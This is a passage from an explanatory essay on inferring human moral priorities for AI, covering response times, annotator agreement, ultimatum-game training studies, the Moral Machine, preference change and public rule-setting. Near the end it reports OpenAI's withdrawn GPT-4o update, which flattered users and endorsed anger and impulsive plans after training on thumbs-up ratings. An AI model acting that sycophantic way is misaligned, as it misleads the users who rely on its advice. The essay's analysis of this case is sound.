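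This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The times could also have been uninformative because people compare long texts differently from foods or payments. An annotator may decide halfway through the second answer, or read more carefully because they care about the topic. The researchers sorted the texts into only eight length bands, so reading times still varied within each band. To separate these explanations, a dataset would need to record when an annotator first marks a preference, before the other tasks begin.

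Stated strength may have helped so little partly because the method couldn't use it for about a third of the comparisons. A ranking needs comparisons of different strengths, so the researchers paired a clear preference with a slight one from the same annotator. Comparisons without a partner showed only which option the annotator chose. The strength labels are also noisy, because people judge their own preferences imperfectly.

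### What agreement measures

Agreement gave the best result, but it isn't purely a measure of how many people chose the same answer. The score also includes the strengths that annotators stated:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{(\text{clear for}-\text{clear against})+0.5\,(\text{slight for}-\text{slight against})}{\text{number of annotators}}$$

"For" means in favour of the answer labelled as preferred in the training data. The score is 0.5 if all four annotators slightly prefer that answer, or if two clearly prefer it and two call it a tie.

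Agreement also requires more annotations than response time does. The choice-only model learned from one randomly chosen annotation per pair, while the agreement score used all four. With agreement, the method matched choice-only training on RewardBench 2 using about 30% fewer pairs, but about 2.8 times as many annotations. A fairer comparison would have given the choice-only model all four annotations too.

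Moral questions raise another problem, because agreement can show developers where a group is united but not how much each side cares where it is divided. Boerstler and colleagues' participants split almost evenly over one pair of kidney patients, although most of them had fairly firm views. Agreement on that pair was close to zero, so ResponseRank would treat it as a weak preference.

Response times could in principle provide that information, if developers recorded them properly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* states that standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times and argues that they should. MultiPref includes times, but only for each annotation as a whole. The gains with measured times came from choices about money and food, where people had very little to read, so developers can't assume that the same methods will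 work on long chatbot answers or moral dilemmas.

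## Are the priorities people reveal the ones an AI should follow?

Even if developers recorded response times properly and estimated every annotator's exchange rates without error, they would learn only how people choose in a survey. They wouldn't know whether those people want a machine to choose the same way, or whether they would stand by their choices after thinking them over.

### Choosing differently when an AI is learning

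In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), Treiman, Ho and Kool tested whether people act differently when they believe an AI will learn from them. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, neither player gets anything, but many people still reject offers they find unfair.

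In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. The proposals offered them between $1 and $6, and half were supposedly from an AI and half from other people. The team told 110 participants that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3, by about 0.36 standard deviations (calculated from the published test statistics). The two groups treated larger offers alike.

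An AI that made fair offers would have earned these participants more in the later session, where the bonuses were three times as large. The second experiment therefore added 107 people who read that only others would face the AI. They rejected low offers about as often as the 127 who expected to face it themselves. Both groups rejected them more often than the control group of 101, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, so personal gain can't be the whole explanation.

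The sacrifice was small, though, because participants received only 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. Turning down $3 cost them 15 cents if that round came up, and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake. The training groups, unlike the control group, also saw a webcam icon in every round as a reminder that the AI was learning, so some people may have rejected low offers because they felt watched.

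*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports a larger set of five experiments that found the same shift towards fairness. People who had trained an AI also kept rejecting low offers in a later session, after the researchers had told them their answers would no longer train an AI. The researchers conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. In WashU's news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says the motive is unclear. Participants may not have felt any duty to improve the AI, and the set-up may simply have brought out an existing tendency to reject unfair offers.

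*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) looked at the motive in three more experiments. This time the AI would learn how to respond to proposals, including some from the participants themselves. Someone who planned ahead for personal gain would accept low offers, because that earned money immediately and taught the AI to accept their own low offers later. Participants still rejected unfair offers, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberation. But someone might also reject an unfair offer after thinking carefully and deciding that an AI shouldn't learn to put up with unfair treatment. Equating deliberation with the pursuit of personal gain would misclassify that choice as intuitive.

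Whether the shift is a bias that developers need to account for, as the researchers describe it, depends on what the AI is for. A system that predicts which offers people will accept needs data on their ordinary behaviour. For a system that divides resources on other people's behalf, the answers people give when they know they are training it may be better evidence of what they want it to do. Developers could measure the difference in a kidney survey by telling a random half of participants that their answers will help train an allocation system. If the two halves gave different exchange rates, the developers would have to decide which set of answers to use.

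### Holding machines to other standards

People also judge machines and humans differently when they only read about them. In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues described to participants a runaway mine train that either a repairman or a robot could divert, killing one person to save several. Participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the repairman, and blamed the robot more than the repairman for not making it. If a developer programmed a robot to do what people said a human should do, it would make such sacrifices less often than those people wanted.

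People also judge machines and humans differently when the choice isn't about saving lives. Researchers asked 2,658 people in the UK and the US how socially appropriate it is for a language model to divide money on someone's behalf. When the recipient had no say, people rated a machine's offers as somewhat less appropriate than a human's, although the most common rating was the same. When the recipient could refuse, people thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a human.

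In 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that the same people held conflicting preferences about self-driving cars. In one survey, 76% of participants said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People liked the idea of others buying cars that would do this, but preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice. On a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

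Economists would usually treat purchases as better evidence of preferences, because buyers bear the consequences. But a purchase shows what someone wants for themselves and their family, and the moral question also concerns pedestrians, who don't take part in the purchase. An AI that learned from car sales would give priority to passengers because they pay.

The design of a survey can also keep people from saying what they want. Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which group of characters would die. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that this forces people to discriminate. They found that people preferred equal treatment when a survey allowed that answer.

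One defence of the Moral Machine is that visitors who wanted equal treatment could have clicked at random, which would have pulled the measured preferences towards zero. The preference for sparing the young was far from zero, at 0.49. But the average would also be 0.49 if 49% of visitors always spared the young and 51% clicked at random because they thought age shouldn't matter. The figure therefore shows that many visitors favoured the young, but not that most did.

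Visitors who wanted equal treatment may not have clicked at random, either. Someone can think that a car should ignore age and still pick the child when a website requires a choice. Their click shows what they would do if they had to discriminate, but not whether they think a car should discriminate at all. People can give their view on that only if the survey includes that question.

### Separating values from errors

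Developers may not be able to resolve these conflicts by watching a person in more situations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of watching would be enough to reveal a person's real values. People make systematic mistakes, so an AI that learns from behaviour has to infer both what a person values and how they turn those values into choices. Different combinations of the two can produce exactly the same behaviour.

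Suppose someone always gives the kidney to the patient with a child. Here are two explanations.

| What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Giving the kidney to the parent | Picks what they value more |
| Giving the kidney to the patient without children | Picks what they value less |

The second explanation is absurd, but it predicts every choice as well as the first does. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, *R* is a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person values it. A planner, *p*, turns the reward function into a policy, *π*, which is the full list of what the person would do in every situation. The opposite planner, −*p*, does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. The two minus signs then cancel:

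$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

More observations can't help, because the argument already assumes that the AI knows the person's whole policy, meaning what they would do in every situation. Without any assumption about the planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy, every reward function fits that policy. Whatever the AI then does, it falls short under some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

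When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help either, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The reversed explanation is hardly longer than the sensible one, since it adds only two minus signs. Others are shorter still, such as one in which the person values nothing and merely carries out a fixed list of actions. Any explanation has to produce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself, and the fixed list comes close to that limit. A sensible explanation also has to describe the person's values and biases separately, which takes more code. Someone could design a programming language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their result holds for any reasonable language.

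People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share assumptions about how values lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose building them into AI systems, rather than concluding that nobody can know what other people value. The standard choice model already assumes that people tend to choose what they value more and that their mistakes are random. If a person's mistakes are systematic, the model counts them as values. For example, if a sad photograph sways someone's choice, the model gives more weight to whatever the photograph shows.

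### Whether response times escape the problem

Response times cannot rule out this reversal of values either. The drift-diffusion model assumes that evidence builds up towards the option the person values more. If we instead assume that it builds up towards the option they value less, and reverse the values as well, the model predicts the same choices and response times.

The problem also arises without such an odd assumption. Suppose a person has a boundary of 1 and a drift rate of 1 towards the parent. They choose the parent 88% of the time, with a mean decision time of 0.76. The choices and times would be the same whether the whole drift rate reflected concern for the child, or concern contributed 0.4 and a touching photograph of the child contributed the other 0.6.

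An experimenter could remove the photograph. If the drift rate fell to 0.4, that would show how much the photograph had contributed, but not whether it had misled the person or reminded them of something that matters. A developer who sets the drift rate at 0.4 has decided that it misled them. Testing the model on new choices can't settle whether the photograph misled the person, because the model predicts the same answers however the developer labels the photograph's effect.

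Response times narrow down the possibilities once a developer assumes, for example, that an early lean towards an answer is a bias and that the drift rate reflects the person's values. But the experiments on reluctance to act showed that what a model treats as bias may include a moral view, and whether an AI should copy that view is a moral question.

One way to make progress is to show people that the photograph changed their answers and ask whether they want it to count. Their reply is also behaviour and could be mistaken, so giving it more authority than their original choices is another normative assumption. But many people would accept that assumption, and the person concerned can dispute the result.

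### When a person changes their mind

Some answers changed when people answered the same kidney questions again, so even a developer who trusts people's choices has to decide which to follow. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should use the earlier preference, the later one, an average of the two, or neither.

Suppose someone's choices in the first session imply that having a child counts as much as eight more years of life, and their choices in the last session imply two. The average is five years. The AI then has to choose between a parent and a childless patient who would gain more years.

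| Extra years for the childless patient | Rate from first session (8) | Rate from last session (2) | Average rate (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Parent | Childless patient | Parent |
| 6 | Parent | Childless patient | Childless patient |

The right rule depends on why the rate changed. If the two estimates differ only because of noise, the average is the best guess. If the person came to think that children should count for less, the average is a rate they may never have held, and the last session is a better guide. If they were tired by the last session and had stopped reading the line about children, the first session is better.

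Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow legitimate changes, which reflect new values or better reasoning, and ignore arbitrary ones, such as those due to fatigue. This distinction is hard to apply to their own data, in which many participants shifted towards using fewer features. An AI should probably ignore that shift if it came from fatigue, but follow it if participants were working out what mattered to them.

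Keswani and colleagues suggest two explanations for people whose answers kept wavering and who kept using many features. These people may not have formed a preference yet, in which case the survey should continue until they do. Or they may want to consider every case in full because so much is at stake. In that case, the AI could follow their current preferences while the developers show them where they contradicted themselves.

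Each existing training method suits one kind of change in people's answers. Some give more weight to a person's latest choices, which makes sense if the person is learning. Others are robust to noisy answers, which makes sense if the changes are random. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer has to know why a person's answers changed before choosing a method, and can seldom tell from that person's choices alone. They recommend collecting people's reasons too. A survey could show someone two of their answers that conflict and ask which one they stand by, and why.

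An answer given after reflection arguably should count most, because the person has had a chance to notice mistakes. But for some judgments, such as assessing evidence in a trial, reflection can take hours. One group of researchers proposed collecting many judgments made in 30 seconds or ten minutes, adding a smaller number of slow ones, and training a model to predict the slow ones. Quick answers then serve as evidence of what the person would conclude later, and developers can use the slow answers to check how good that evidence is.

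The answer people reach on reflection may also depend on which arguments they see. A person who rereads the kidney question after seeing an argument about fairness to childless patients may reach a different view than after seeing one about orphans, so whoever writes the materials has some influence over the answer. Giving everyone the strongest arguments on both sides, in random order, would reduce this influence. Reflection may also leave the answer unchanged. In experiments on sacrificial dilemmas, encouraging or preventing reflection barely changed people's judgments on average.

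If taking part in the training changes people, testing them again later may not reveal the change. The participants in the ultimatum games kept rejecting low offers after the training had ended. A developer who retested them might find that their choices agreed with the original data and conclude that the AI had learned a stable preference, even though the training had helped to produce that preference.

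### Two systems that learned from behaviour

Companies have already trained large systems on signals of what users like. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's account of the update lists several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The problem was hard to see in the usual data because users in a comparison test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no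 specific test for sycophancy at that stage, released it anyway.

The OpenAI episode shows that people can prefer individual answers from a system that they, or the company, would reject on seeing its overall behaviour. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer at that moment. Someone who is angry with a friend may like being told they are right, but not want an adviser who always says so. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

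The evidence from social media is more direct, because researchers asked users about the posts themselves. Twitter's ranking algorithm chose posts based on predicted engagement, such as likes and replies. In a 2023 study published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked several hundred users what they thought of those posts and of the most recent ones from the accounts they followed. The algorithm showed more political posts that expressed anger or attacked the other side, and users didn't prefer the political posts it chose.

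The team also worked out what would happen if the platform ranked posts by users' stated preferences. People would see less anger and hostility, but possibly also fewer posts from the other side of politics. So following stated preferences has a drawback too, at least for anyone who thinks citizens should hear opposing views.

Neither system involved trading one moral value against another, so these cases don't show whether people's choices about who gets a kidney are a bad guide to their priorities for allocating kidneys. Clicks and ratings are also less deliberate than answers to a survey about who should live. But both companies had far more data than any moral survey, and the extra data didn't correct the error. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of whatever the signal measures, so if the signal measures what catches people's attention, more data won't make it an accurate measure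 of their values.

### Who should have the last word?

One argument for following revealed priorities is that they show how much of one value people will give up for another, which stated principles usually don't. Researchers can also test these trade-offs on new choices. Another argument is that following revealed priorities limits how much developers can substitute their own opinions. A developer who is free to discard any choice that looks mistaken can end up building an AI that follows the developer's values, while claiming that it follows the public's.

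The case for following considered judgments is that people want to be able to endorse what an AI does in their name. Keswani and colleagues argue that people will trust an AI less if it misses legitimate changes in their moral views. A patient who loses a kidney to someone else is also owed a reason, and the fact that study participants tended to choose the other patient is a weak one. However, even sincere considered judgments may be a poor guide to what people would accept in practice. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save others but didn't want to ride in them, and such cars would save nobody if nobody bought them.

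Both positions leave out people who never took the survey. Even if most participants, after careful thought, wanted to put older patients last, older patients could reasonably object that a majority had no right to decide this. This objection is the main argument for a third position, that public institutions should set the rules and treat choices and considered judgments as evidence.

Germany took roughly this approach to automated driving. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport minister published 20 rules. They put human life ahead of animals and property, as most Moral Machine visitors did. They also ban distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental condition. The commission rejected offsetting victims against one another, but said general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It held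 that genuine dilemmas depend too much on the actual situation for anyone to standardize the answers in advance.

A commission can be wrong, and its members are less representative of the public than the respondents to a good survey. But it has to publish its rules and reasons, so people can challenge them and a legislature can change them. The commission can use surveys to learn where people will resist its rules. If 80% of people want cars to spare children first, the government should at least explain why it forbids this.

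Rules of this kind also leave open how much extra risk of a minor injury to several people would justify a small reduction in one person's risk of death. Cars have to make trade-offs like this whenever they set their speed or their distance from a cyclist. Exchange rates from surveys could inform such decisions, within limits that the public institution sets.

A public body might allow a kidney allocation system to consider life years and waiting time, but not whether a patient has dependent children. The developers could then set the weight on children to zero, but whether that removes the preference for parents depends on where the data came from. In most of Keswani and colleagues' questions, the software drew each patient's features independently at random, so the weights on life years and waiting time don't reflect a preference for parents. In records of real decisions, features are often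 correlated. If parents tend to be younger than other patients and so have more years to gain, a model trained without data on children will give too much weight to life years, and the AI will still favour parents.
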